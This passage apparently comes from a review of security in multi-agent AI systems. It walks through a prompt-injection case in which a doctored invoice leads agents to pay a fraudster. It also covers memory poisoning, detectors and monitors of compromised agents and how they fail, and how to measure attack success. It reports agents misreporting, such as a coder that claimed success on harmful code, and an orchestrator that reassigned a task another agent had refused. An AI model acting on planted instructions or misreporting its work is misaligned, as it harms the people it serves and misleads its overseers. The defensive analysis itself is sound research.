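Goswami's Agentic JWT is the most detailed of these designs. The company first registers its agents and workflows with an identity provider, the server that issues tokens. When an agent needs to call a service, the following happens:

1. A software library inside the agent's program computes the agent's hash and notes the current workflow step and the agents that led to it.
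2. The identity provider compares these with the registered versions.
3. If they match, it issues an "intent token" for that agent and that step.
4. The agent signs its request with a private key that matches the token, so a stolen copy of the token is useless by itself.

The accounts assistant's registered workflow would be to read the invoice, compare it with the order and pay. Visiting the attacker's web page isn't part of that workflow, so the web reader could not get a token for the visit. But the attacker's website wouldn't require a token, so the design would stop the visit only if the company's own gateway also required one for outgoing requests. The payment is a registered step, so the token would allow it unless the token's details included the account number.

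A hash of the instruction has the same limit, because the same authentic request, "Pay the attached invoice", can lead to either a legitimate payment or a fraudulent one.

Registered workflows also fit poorly with orchestrators that replan, because every new sequence of steps must be registered. Goswami lists this as a scaling problem and lets companies turn workflow tracking off, which reduces protection. The library also reports its own hash to show that nobody has altered it, but an altered library could report the original hash. Goswami's optional hardware-backed attestation would be a stronger check.

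Goswami has a patent pending on the design and reports that a prototype blocked all the threats, but is leaving the full results for a later paper. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), a version submitted to the internet's main standards body, is an individual draft meant to inform, not to become a standard.

### A valid signature on a false statement

A signature shows who signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures would therefore expose messages rewritten in transit, as in He and colleagues' attack, but they would not expose the doctored invoice. The file reader would sign an accurate summary of the invoice, the coder would sign a payment record based on that summary, and both signatures would be valid.

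The signatures could make matters worse if the payments agent took them as evidence that the account number was correct. To judge that, the agent needs to know where the number came from, which it can learn from labels like those in CaMeL and FIDES but not from a signature.

### Taking authority back

Revocation is hard because agents that can narrow a token by themselves can also pass it on without telling anyone. The gateway that issued the macaroon for the paper invoice has no list of who holds copies. It can reject the identifier at the start of the chain, but that cancels every token derived from it, including those that honest agents are using.

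Birgisson and colleagues describe four general strategies:

- **Short lifetimes.** The token expires within minutes or seconds. Long tasks then need renewals, each of which is a chance to refuse.
- **Freshness conditions.** The holder must show recent proof, for instance from a service that tracks revocations.
- **An outside record.** Every checkpoint consults a list of revoked tokens, so an out-of-date list lets revoked tokens through.
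- **Split credentials.** The holder must gather several parts shortly before use, and any party that supplies one can withhold it.

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker avoids the problem of unknown copies by issuing the token for each handover itself. It tracks which token came from which and can cancel one branch, but no agent can delegate while the broker is down. That tradeoff seems reasonable for payments, but a company might accept slower revocation for agents that only read public web pages.

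Revoking a token also doesn't undo what an agent has already done with it. Before losing access, the agent may have created a password, started another agent or saved a false account number. Yang and colleagues therefore caution that revocation alone may not recover authority or data that has already spread, and cleaning these up is a separate job.

### Choosing a subagent by its label

Credentials help software decide what to permit. An orchestrator must also choose which agent to consult and whose answer to act on, often based on little more than an agent's name. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much the name affects these choices.

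In the TrustFork benchmark, an orchestrator can consult four subagents. One has a private goal that leads to harm, such as following a planted instruction, and the other three serve the user. In one of the 30 scenarios, the user wants to free disk space, and the installed cleaning tool contains a script that deletes every cache folder. Each scenario has 63 versions, combining seven ways of displaying the subagents' identities, three risky goals and three rules on how many subagents to consult. Each display either hides the identities or gives a true or false model name, price tier or relation to the orchestrator's model family.

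Mao and colleagues ran eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in up to three harnesses (the software that connects an orchestrator to its subagents). This gave 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs. A language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed reasonably well with expert labels on a sample of 96.

The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on actions. The risky response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

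Mao and colleagues attribute such shifts to the label alone, but the design doesn't fully support this. The benchmark also has four line-ups of models behind the labels, and the line-up can't vary independently across the 63 versions. In their printed examples, the line-up changed with the label, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves.

The main finding is that when another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems. But in the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness, such contradictions were absent from 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and from 48.8% when it had to consult all four.

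Among tasks in which at least one subagent gave an unsafe response, consulting all four subagents cut the share in which the orchestrator adopted an unsafe recommendation from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the risk spread only five percentage points less often. The timing of the orchestrator's correction mattered more. With all four consulted, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. The source of the correction also mattered. Orchestrators still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from the same model family, and in 3.3% when it came from another.

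Mao and colleagues also tested three defences on one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. They hid the labels, proved them genuine (attestation), or required a check before any change to the user's files. The table shows the harm score at the end of the run (higher is worse).

| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check before acting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
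| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attestation raised the harm score in all three harnesses, which Mao and colleagues attribute to proof making the label more credible. But the rise in OpenClaw was negligible, and in Pi attestation improved six of the seven other measures. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures across the harnesses but slightly increased final harm in two of them. The study tested only one model, so its evidence against attestation is suggestive at best.

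The explanation is still plausible, because proving which model a subagent runs on does not show what instructions it has received. A company could keep both benefits by giving verified identities to the gateway, which needs them to apply its policies, and leaving brand names out of what the orchestrator reads.

### Trust scores and votes

A system can judge an agent by its record instead of its brand name. Yang and colleagues describe several defences that raise or lower an agent's influence according to its past behaviour or signals in its messages. Reputation scores work best against agents that are consistently bad. An attacker can process forty small invoices honestly and cheat on the next, and a prompt injection can compromise an agent with a perfect record within a single task. If a vendor replaces an agent's model, the score still reflects the old model's behaviour. Agents can also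 manipulate scores based on recommendations by vouching for one another, as the fake auditors on Microsoft's platform did.

Voting spreads the decision over several agents. The classical result on faulty members covers groups that must agree without a trusted party to count the votes. If *f* of *n* members may lie or stay silent, the group needs *f* < *n*/3. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. Faulty members may never answer, so the group can wait for only *n* − *f* votes.
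2. Any two sets of *n* − *f* members have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common.
3. An honest member votes the same way in both sets. If at least one of the shared members is honest, the sets can't reach opposite decisions.
4. At most *f* of the shared members are faulty, so an honest one is certain if *n* − 2*f* > *f*, which means *n* > 3*f*.

A group of seven agents can therefore tolerate two faulty members. The group waits for five votes, any two sets of five share at least three agents, and at least one of those is honest. With three faulty agents, the group can wait for only four votes, and two sets of four may share only one agent. If that agent is faulty, it can vote "pay" in one set and "refuse" in the other. This attack won't necessarily succeed, but the voting rule no longer guarantees that it will fail. Yang and colleagues use the same example of three malicious agents among seven.

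If a trusted gateway counts the votes and accepts only one from each agent, a simple majority is enough, so four honest agents can outvote three faulty ones. A company with its own control plane will often have such a gateway.

Neither rule ensures a correct decision. The classical guarantee is that honest members agree, and seven honest agents that read the same doctored invoice may agree to pay it. Yang and colleagues point out that agents with the same model, prompt or sources can make the same mistakes. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of fooling any one of seven agents. If they fail independently, it fools three or more about 2.6% of the time. If they all run on one model and fail together, it fools all seven 10% of the time, so the vote is no safer than a single agent. Using different models would help, as would giving one voter the supplier file instead of the invoice.

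The fault limit also assumes a known list of members. If anyone can register agents, an attacker can add faulty ones until they exceed the limit. A group of seven honest agents could tolerate three malicious newcomers (three of ten) but not four (four of eleven). The voting system's security therefore depends partly on controlling who may join.

### Trust between organisations

Within one company, a single identity provider can authenticate every agent, but two companies often have no authority that both accept. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, warn that agents then can't readily verify each other, that newcomers may join a task without vetting, and that colluding organisations may hold enough votes to overrule honest ones. They urged developers to pause large-scale deployment until these problems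 were solved, but companies have since begun to run A2A in production.

Two companies that already trade can exchange public keys when they sign a contract. The paper supplier could then sign its invoices, and an attacker with access only to its mailbox could not alter one without invalidating the signature. The attacker would then send a message claiming that the supplier has a new key. The company should confirm that by phone, as it would a new account number.

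Agents with no prior relationship need some other basis for trust. Prakash's protocol can base an agent's identity on a web domain, which shows that the agent belongs to whoever controls that domain. But a fraudster who registers a similar-looking domain gets an equally valid identity.

Passing authority between companies is harder still. OAuth tokens work between companies only after they have linked their authorisation servers, and *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications define no consistent way to describe an agent acting for a user across organisations. A public-key format such as Biscuit lets the other company verify a token without a shared server, but both companies must still agree on what the token's restrictions mean. If a gateway receives the restriction "only for this order" but has no record of the order, it can't check the restriction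 and should refuse the request.

It is safer for each company to keep a gateway at its own boundary and issue outside agents narrow tokens that work only at that gateway. A rented web-reading agent, for example, would get permission only to return pages for one task.

If something goes wrong, neither company can see the whole path. Ko and colleagues point out that each organisation keeps its own logs, and that legal and privacy rules forbid sharing them in full. The two companies could at least sign every request that passes between them and each keep a copy. They could then establish who asked for a disputed payment without opening the rest of their records, though the signed requests would not show what had prompted the agent to ask.

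## Detecting compromised agents and undoing the damage

A compromised agent keeps its valid credentials, so a defender has to recognise it by its behaviour. The control plane records much of the evidence, including who sent which message to whom, which tools each agent called and which calls the gateway refused. *AgentShield* (2026) adds decoy tools that no legitimate task needs, so any call to one is suspicious. The decoys and a check on tool-call parameters together caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini obeyed and all 125 that GPT-5-mini obeyed, with no false alarms in 485 normal runs on GPT-4o-mini. But decoys would probably miss the doctored invoice, because the payments agent sends the money with its ordinary bank tool.

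### From logged messages to a quarantined agent

Other detectors look for patterns in the agents' conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe one that runs after each round of messages:

1. It converts each agent's messages into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. It builds a graph in which each agent is a node and each link carries a vector for the messages sent along it.
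3. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector several times, mixing in the vectors of the agents that send it messages. The result reflects what the agent has heard as well as what it has written.
4. The network turns each result into a probability that the agent is compromised.
5. For the next round, G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of every agent it judges compromised.

Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard's detector on labelled conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, then applied it to other models and larger teams. After three rounds in a team of 65 agents, 50.8% misbehaved without G-Safeguard and 11.5% with it. But in tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies.

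In a test with role-playing agents, the detector identified attackers with over 80% accuracy, but Wang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. Accuracy alone is a weak measure because, if one agent in ten is compromised, a detector that never flags any agent is 90% accurate.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan et al., 2026) measured both rates, using attacks written to look like ordinary messages. When agents took turns in fixed rounds to answer common-sense questions, G-Safeguard flagged 82% of the compromised agents and 20% of the honest ones. When agents worked independently as tasks arrived, which is common in orchestrated systems, it flagged 55% of the compromised agents and 45% of the honest ones, little better than guessing. These figures are averages with standard deviations of about 30 percentage points, and they come from a paper that proposes a rival detector.

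Even the better rates would produce many false alarms in a mostly honest team. With one compromised agent among twenty, G-Safeguard would flag about four honest agents per round, so fewer than one flagged agent in five would be compromised.

False alarms can do harm because the defender may remove an agent that the team needs. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, with five specialised agents, the share of tasks that produced any answer fell from 96% to 68% when G-Safeguard isolated suspected agents. In the accounts assistant, cutting off the file reader would leave no agent to open invoices.

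An agent can still use its tools after its messages are cut off. A compromised payments agent could use them to call the bank, so the control plane would also have to suspend it in the registry.

### Checking a message before delivery

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised when G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to act earlier by estimating how a message would affect the team before any agent receives it.

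SAIGuard represents each agent's role, memory, tools and history as a vector and adds the new message to the recipient's vector. A graph neural network then roughly simulates several rounds of conversation without running the agents. A second network, trained only on normal conversations, reconstructs the resulting state of each agent and of the whole team. Its error is small for familiar states, so a large error suggests that the message would push the team into unusual behaviour.

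SAIGuard flags the message if the error for the team or for any agent exceeds a threshold:

threshold = *m* + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

Here *m* is the median error in normal runs, and MAD is the median distance of those errors from *m*. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation. SAIGuard blocks flagged messages from outside. If someone has altered a message between two agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender write it again. This would not help if the sender were compromised.

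The attack success rate, averaged over four kinds of attack and four topologies, was 34.6% with no defence, 17.4% with G-Safeguard and 5.4% with SAIGuard. About three-quarters of SAIGuard's advantage over G-Safeguard came from memory poisoning, where the rate was 3.4% with SAIGuard and 39.7% with G-Safeguard. The two had similar rates on prompt injection, at 8.5% and 9.4%.

On one memory-poisoning dataset, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the harmful messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were harmful. But it might also block an unusual message that is true, such as news that the paper supplier has changed banks, so a company would want a person to review such messages.

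Comparisons across these papers are unreliable. Memory attacks drawn from the same benchmark succeed against G-Safeguard 6% of the time in Xu and colleagues' tests and about 40% of the time in Shi and colleagues'.

### Local and global monitors

A monitor attached to one agent can miss an attack that depends on several. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives collusion as an example, because each agent has access to only its own part of the conversation. The OMNI-LEAK attack also combined steps that were harmless by themselves. In a pilot study by Shi and colleagues, a tool attack changed no single agent's state by more than 3.0% but changed the combined state of a six-agent team by 51.8%. The size of that gap depends on how Shi and colleagues combined the states.

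A global monitor covers the whole team but often works from coarser logs, as Yang and colleagues point out. If the central log contains only the file reader's summary, it may omit the hidden line in the invoice. A monitor beside the file reader could compare the summary with the original file.

Xu and colleagues' own detector, AcMAS, goes further into the agent. It takes the activations, the numbers inside the model as it writes a reply, and compares them with the average from normal runs. If *h* is the agent's activation vector and *μ* the normal average, the deviation is

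δ = 1 − cos(*h*, *μ*)

where the cosine is near 1 when the two point the same way. AcMAS flags the agent if δ exceeds 0.12. In the tests where G-Safeguard did poorly, AcMAS flagged 94% to 95% of compromised agents and 4% to 5% of honest ones. It requires access to the model's internals, so a company couldn't use it on a rented web reader. Xu and colleagues also leave open how it would perform against an attacker who shifts the activations gradually.

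Another local check compares an agent's behaviour under several assigned personas. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) tested it on 800 agents, 70% of them infected. The check found up to 100% of the infected agents and flagged fewer than 7.1% of the healthy ones.

Combining coverage of the whole team with detail about each agent seems to work best. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that covers the whole team and uses each agent's incoming messages, memory and tool results. With this defence, memory attacks compromised 7.7% of agents in a randomly connected team. The figure rose to 25.7% when the defence had only the agents' replies, partly because it needs the fuller records to make repairs.

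### When no agent checks the whole result

Agents may also notice a problem and do nothing about it, like the Crew AI coder that wrote warnings beside harmful code and reported success. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this without any attacker. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to teams, using five Claude models. The tasks were a classifier for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a news recommender and ten consulting proposals.

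For the sepsis classifier, the team was a project manager and eight coders. The classifier had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the percentage of cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's classifier than for the single agent's. The gap was 35 to 36 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 for the other two models. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the news recommender, at 3 points, so neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how safely its teams would work on another.

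Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own modules, so the team was less likely to test the complete classifier, discover that it missed patients, or fix it. The table compares several changes with the ordinary team. The last column gives the gain that remains after adjusting statistically for testing, discovery and fixing.

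| Change | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The safety lead was a coder assigned to check the whole system and allowed to change any file. Most of the lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the role worked by getting agents to test the system and fix what they found. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work. The document had little effect on testing but seems to have made each coder's decisions more cautious. It helped only modestly and inconsistently by itself, and combining it with the safety lead was the most reliable approach.

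A group chat gave agents somewhere to raise problems but made none of them responsible for the whole system. It helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but the average gain was not statistically significant. Having agents review each other's work was also unreliable.

The explanation is less certain than the gap. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour and had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. On the recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

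A company could similarly assign one agent to compare each finished payment with the employee's request. But an agent that can change every file is an attractive target, so this one should be able to stop payments but not make or alter them.

### Why removing the source is not enough

By the time a monitor raises the alarm, the coder may already have saved the attacker's account number in the supplier file. Deleting the doctored invoice and replacing the file reader would then leave the false number in place for the next genuine invoice.

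An agent's memory can preserve the number too. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with two operations:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_{t+1} = ρ(M_t, x_{t+1})

After session *t*, the update U combines the old memory with τ_t, the record of that session. Before the next session, the retrieval step ρ selects the memories c_{t+1} relevant to the new task x_{t+1}. If the agent read planted text during session *t*, that text is in τ_t, so it can enter the memory and return in later sessions without further work by the attacker.

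Yang and colleagues therefore treat recovery as a separate problem from containment, and one that researchers test less directly.

### Tracing the damage and replaying the work

To find what a planted text has affected, the company needs records that connect the text to later memories, files and actions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that follows content through tool calls and tracks its origin when an agent stores and later retrieves it. On 400 scenarios written for the test, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows from a source to a later action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real.

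Yan and colleagues' PropGuard combines tracing with repair. It represents each agent in each round as a separate node, with links for messages and for what the agent carries over between rounds. A fast scoring model picks the three most suspicious nodes. A second model, trained on simulated attacks, follows the links from these nodes to find where the harm spread. A language model then classifies the nodes as harmful or harmless and attributes the harm to a message, a tool result, a memory or the agent itself.

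PropGuard treats a harmful node as a source if no harmful node comes before it. It repairs the sources, for example by cleaning a memory, and then reruns everything that depended on them. In one case, the first three agents it flagged were all honest agents that had received messages from the attackers. It still traced the harm back to every attacker, though it also treated one honest agent as a source.

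The randomly connected team withstood memory attacks in 53.3% of tasks with no defence, 80.0% with G-Safeguard and 93.3% with PropGuard. PropGuard's figure fell to 85.0% when it cut agents off instead of repairing the source. These tasks produced only answers, which a system can recompute, but rerunning the accounts assistant with its real tools could pay an invoice twice. The gateway should therefore hold all payments during a replay.

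After the invoice attack, the company might have to deal with the following:

| What may remain | Where to look | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or scheduled job started by a compromised agent | Agent registry and task scheduler | Stop it |
| Password or token created during the attack | Identity provider's log | Revoke it and everything derived from it |
| False number in the supplier file | Gateway's record of changes since the invoice arrived | Enter the number that the supplier confirms by phone |
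| Copies in agents' memories | Entries that contain the number or derive from the invoice | Remove those entries |
| Payment to the attacker | Bank statement | Ask the bank to recall it |

The order matters because if the company corrects the supplier file first, a leftover agent or someone with a stolen password could put the false number back. Restoring the whole file from an old backup would be quicker, but it would also undo every legitimate change made since the backup.

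### Repairing memory

Memory repair often deletes too much. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested repairs across 24 agent configurations. Among the successfully poisoned cases, repair removed the poisoned memory in 86.3% but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Li, Guo and Yu, 2026) presents DREAM, a more selective method that needs no extra training. DREAM first reactivates memories weakly, with small disturbances, because poisoned memories tend to be less stable. It then looks for abnormal patterns in how the memories respond, suppresses those it classifies as harmful, and strengthens the rest. DREAM cut attack success rates by more than 95% against backdoor poisoning, in which planted memories affect the agent when a trigger appears. In poisoned multi-agent systems, agents using DREAM completed 92.96% of their tasks.

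The false account number might be harder to find, because it looks like any other account number and needs no trigger. DREAM also works only on memory, so the company would still have to correct the supplier file.

### Checking that the system is sound

The company should search every data store for the false number, then rerun the doctored invoice through the repaired system with a test account in place of the bank connection. The rerun is necessary because cleaning up the data may leave the vulnerability open, as happened when OpenAI rebuilt its package repository.

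The testers should also open a new session and ask each agent for the supplier's details, since an agent may retrieve a stored memory only when a task calls for it. They should then process a genuine invoice to check that the clean-up didn't delete the supplier's real account along with the false one. Searches for the false number wouldn't reveal that mistake, but it would prevent the supplier from being paid.

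## What a test of a control has to measure

Suppose that after the fraud, the company adopts a policy of paying only accounts that a person has confirmed. Testers send the doctored invoice through once, and no money leaves. The policy may have stopped the payment, or the file reader may have happened to leave the hidden line out of its summary, in which case the policy was never tested.

The testers can separate these explanations if they decide in advance what they are measuring. The table does this for the payment policy.

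| To settle in advance | Choice for the payment policy |
|---|---|
| Protected property | Money goes only to accounts that a person has confirmed |
| Attacker's position | Outside the company, in control of the supplier's mailbox and a web page |
| Attacker's powers | Can send invoices to a copy of the system and see which ones the policy refuses, but cannot edit the supplier file directly |
| Success event | The test bank records a transfer to the attacker's account |
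| Unit counted | One run, from the employee's request to the end of the task |
| Cost to ordinary work | Share of genuine invoices paid correctly, and number of approvals that people have to give |

The testers then run the same attacks with the policy on and off. If the attacks also fail with the policy off, their failure with it on is not evidence that the policy works. In the tests of multi-CaMeL, for example, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with the policy off.

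The last row is included because a gateway can block every payment to an attacker by refusing all payments. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) placed a detector on a fifth of the communication links in a simulated customer-service team. On the links they had ranked as most critical, it prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% on randomly chosen links. But the team kept only 93.3% of its performance on ordinary tasks, compared with 97.4% for the random placement, so a company might reasonably prefer either.

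### What counts as a success

A scoring program that checks for the wrong sign of success can report a false difference between two attacks. In one experiment in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the program searched each reply for the planted text. The model often quoted that text to say it was ignoring it, and the program counted those replies as successes. Two attacks scored 39% and 7%, but the gap only reflected how often the model quoted each one.

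A language model that judges the results makes errors too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The measured rate is 46% if TPR is 76% and FPR is 16%, and 60% if TPR is 90% and FPR is 30%.

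Judge errors matter most when a control works well. If the control stops every attack, α is 0, but a judge that counts 2% of failed attacks as successes will give a success rate of 2%. For the invoice, the testers can avoid using a judge by reading the test bank's records.

Chouldechova and colleagues also criticise a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses per goal and the 31% from a single response, so the two rates measured different things.

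### One set of runs, three success rates

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. Thirteen of them compute an attack success rate, but the unit counted and the definition of success vary. A 60% rate in one benchmark can therefore measure something different from a 60% rate in another, and the two can't be ranked or averaged unless the definitions match.

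The invoice example shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Suppose testers run the doctored invoice 20 times without the payment policy. This table uses invented numbers and counts each agent once per run.

| Agent | Runs in which it received the attacker's content | Runs in which it passed the content on or acted on it |
|---|---:|---:|
| File reader | 20 | 12 |
| Orchestrator | 12 | 10 |
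| Web reader | 10 | 10 |
| Coder | 10 | 10 |
| Payments agent | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 62 | 46 |

- **Per message:** the agents received 62 poisoned inputs and complied with 46, a rate of 74%.
- **Per agent:** five agents in 20 runs make 100 chances for an agent to serve the attacker, and 46 did, a rate of 46%.
- **Per run:** the attacker got the money in 4 of 20 runs, a rate of 20%.

All three are correct. If the company switches on the policy and it refuses the four payments, the rate per run falls from 20% to zero, while the rate per message falls only from 74% to 68%. Someone who read only the rates per message would think the policy had hardly helped. But the rate per run does not show that the attack still reaches the payments agent in half the runs. Yang and colleagues recommend always naming the unit, and adding results for each stage when a claim is about how an attack spreads.

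*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a privacy benchmark, shows the same problem with real data. It gave teams and single agents tasks involving private records, using five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Private data that the task didn't require appeared in 43.2% of the single agents' final answers and 27.2% of the teams'. However, 68.8% of the team runs leaked data in messages between agents, and 68.9% leaked it through at least one channel. A company could therefore conclude that teams are safer or more dangerous than single agents, depending on whether it counted the messages between agents.

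El Yagoubi and colleagues regard final answers as the fair basis for comparing single-agent and multi-agent systems, since a single agent has no other agents to message. They count an internal message as a leak if it gives an agent more information than it needs, even if no outsider reads it. They also write that checking only final answers misses 41.7% of violations. That figure is the difference between the 68.9% of runs that leaked anywhere and the 27.2% that leaked in the final answer, so it is a share of all runs. Checking only final answers misses about 61% of the runs that leaked.

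### Choosing the single agent to compare with

Yang and colleagues' audit found 21 works that tested failures for which a comparison with a single agent is meaningful, but only six of them made that comparison. The other 15 show that an attack works on a team of agents, but not that it is worse than the same attack on a single agent.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) shows why one such comparison may not be enough. Wang and Mannby gave the coding tool Claude Code a folder of records about invented events and asked which of two people had done what. In one version, five forged documents contradicted the true record. A careful reader could spot the forgery because the supposed correction was older than the record it corrected and lacked a reference line found in all the genuine records. Wang and Mannby counted a failure only if the system gave the forged answer to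 a question it had answered correctly without the forgeries.

| Who read the files | Failures in 180 questions |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 1 |
| Haiku 4.5, reporting to Opus 5 | 75 |
| A second Opus 5, reporting to Opus 5 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 136 |

The third row suggests that the harm seen in the first two has a narrower cause than delegation itself, because handing the files to an equally strong model did no harm. Delegating to Haiku 4.5 also did no harm when the folder contained no forgeries, so the handover alone wasn't garbling the facts.

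The last row complicates the paper's title, because with this attack the team failed much less often than its weakest member did alone. Opus 5 must have caught some of the errors. The right baseline depends on what the company would use instead of the team. If it now uses Opus 5 for everything and wants to save money, it should compare the team with the first row. If the alternative is Haiku 4.5 for everything, the team is an improvement.

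The comparison is also imperfectly matched, because Opus 5 alone had to choose between two names, but when it delegated, it wrote its own instructions and asked for a summary. Wang and Mannby could make the two questions identical only in a test system they had built themselves, so the difference in wording may account for part of the gap in Claude Code.

Srinivasan and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their tests of safety leads. Appointing a lead adds words about safety to the team's prompts, and those words alone might help. The researchers therefore added a second single agent whose prompt had two extra sentences making it responsible for the system's safety. Testers of the payment policy should likewise keep the prompts the same with the policy on and off. If the company announces the policy by warning its agents about fraud, testers should test the warning separately.

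### Changing one link

Testing for failures that exist only in a team, such as collusion in a vote, instead requires changing one relation between the agents. Yang and colleagues found 36 works that needed such a comparison and 12 that made one.

Li and colleagues' *MESA* interferes with links between agents in three ways, each of which measures something different. In the accounts assistant, the testers could **delete** the link from the web reader to the orchestrator. If the fraud stops, the link may have carried it, but the orchestrator may also have changed its plan because an agent was missing. They could instead **mask** the link, so that messages still arrive but contain only filler. This keeps the team's structure the same, so a change in the result is easier to attribute to the content of the messages. They could also **corrupt** the link by replacing true information with false,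 which shows how much damage an attacker could do through that link.

In the customer-service team, corrupting one link turned a correct result into a wrong one about 35% of the time when the agents formed a chain, and about 10% when every agent could talk to every other. Damage was also concentrated within each team, with the most vulnerable fifth of the links accounting for 59% of the successful attacks. Li and colleagues counted only tasks that the team had solved without an attack, so ordinary mistakes didn't count as successful attacks.

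The percentages are rough because the tests used small open models and only 20 customer-service tasks. The method measures the harm that follows if false information enters a link, but not whether a particular attacker could put it there. Testers need to know both to decide which link to protect first.

### From a trace to a cause

Two systems can have the same attack success rate and need different repairs. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) gave the same harmful request to a team of agents built with Magentic-One and another built with LangGraph, and both teams carried it out. The Magentic-One orchestrator recognised the harm but still passed a small step to another agent, which lacked the context to object. That team needs a way to stop the task when the orchestrator recognises harm. The LangGraph orchestrator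 missed the harm, and when one agent refused the job, the orchestrator gave it to a different agent. That team needs a rule that one agent's refusal binds the others.

A trace, the full record of a run, shows this kind of difference. Of the 44 works in the audit, 20 analyse full traces, but Yang and colleagues found only one of these that reports an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Without such a graph, a trace may show that the file reader reported a change of bank and that the coder later wrote a new account number, but not whether the report led the coder to write it.

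Yang and colleagues recommend testing the suspected path by replay or by removing a part, because even a dependency graph doesn't prove a cause. For the invoice, the testers could restore a saved run to the moment before the file reader's report arrives, delete the sentence about the bank and let the run continue. They would also need to continue it several times with the sentence left in, because a model's output can vary between runs. If the money goes to the attacker only when the sentence is there, the sentence was a cause of the payment.

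In 96 of Wang and Mannby's 180 runs with delegation, Haiku 4.5's report mentioned that the forged record lacked proper provenance. Opus 5 gave the forged answer in 21 of those 96 runs (22%) and in 54 of the 84 runs without the warning (64%). Wang and Mannby treat this link as an association because reports without the warning may have differed in other ways, and with another forgery the same omission did not predict failure. A replay that added the warning to those 84 reports and had Opus 5 answer again could settle whether the omission caused the higher failure rate.

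### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the policy is on and 50 attacks all fail. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express how uncertain a measured share is. With no successes in *n* trials, its 95% upper limit is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96

If no attack succeeds in 50 trials, the upper limit on the true success rate is 3.84 / 53.84, or about 7%. If the true rate were 7%, the testers would still see 50 failed attacks in a row about 3% of the time. If it were 1%, they would see them about 61% of the time, so a control that lets through one attack in 100 will usually look perfect in a test of this size. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 380 trials without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,800.

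Those figures assume independent trials. If the testers run ten doctored invoices five times each, and every invoice always produces the same result, they have only ten independent results, and the upper limit is 28%. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes running each task several times and calculating a Wilson or similar interval from all the runs together. That interval would be too narrow whenever repeats of a task tend to agree. Treating each task as one unit would be safer.

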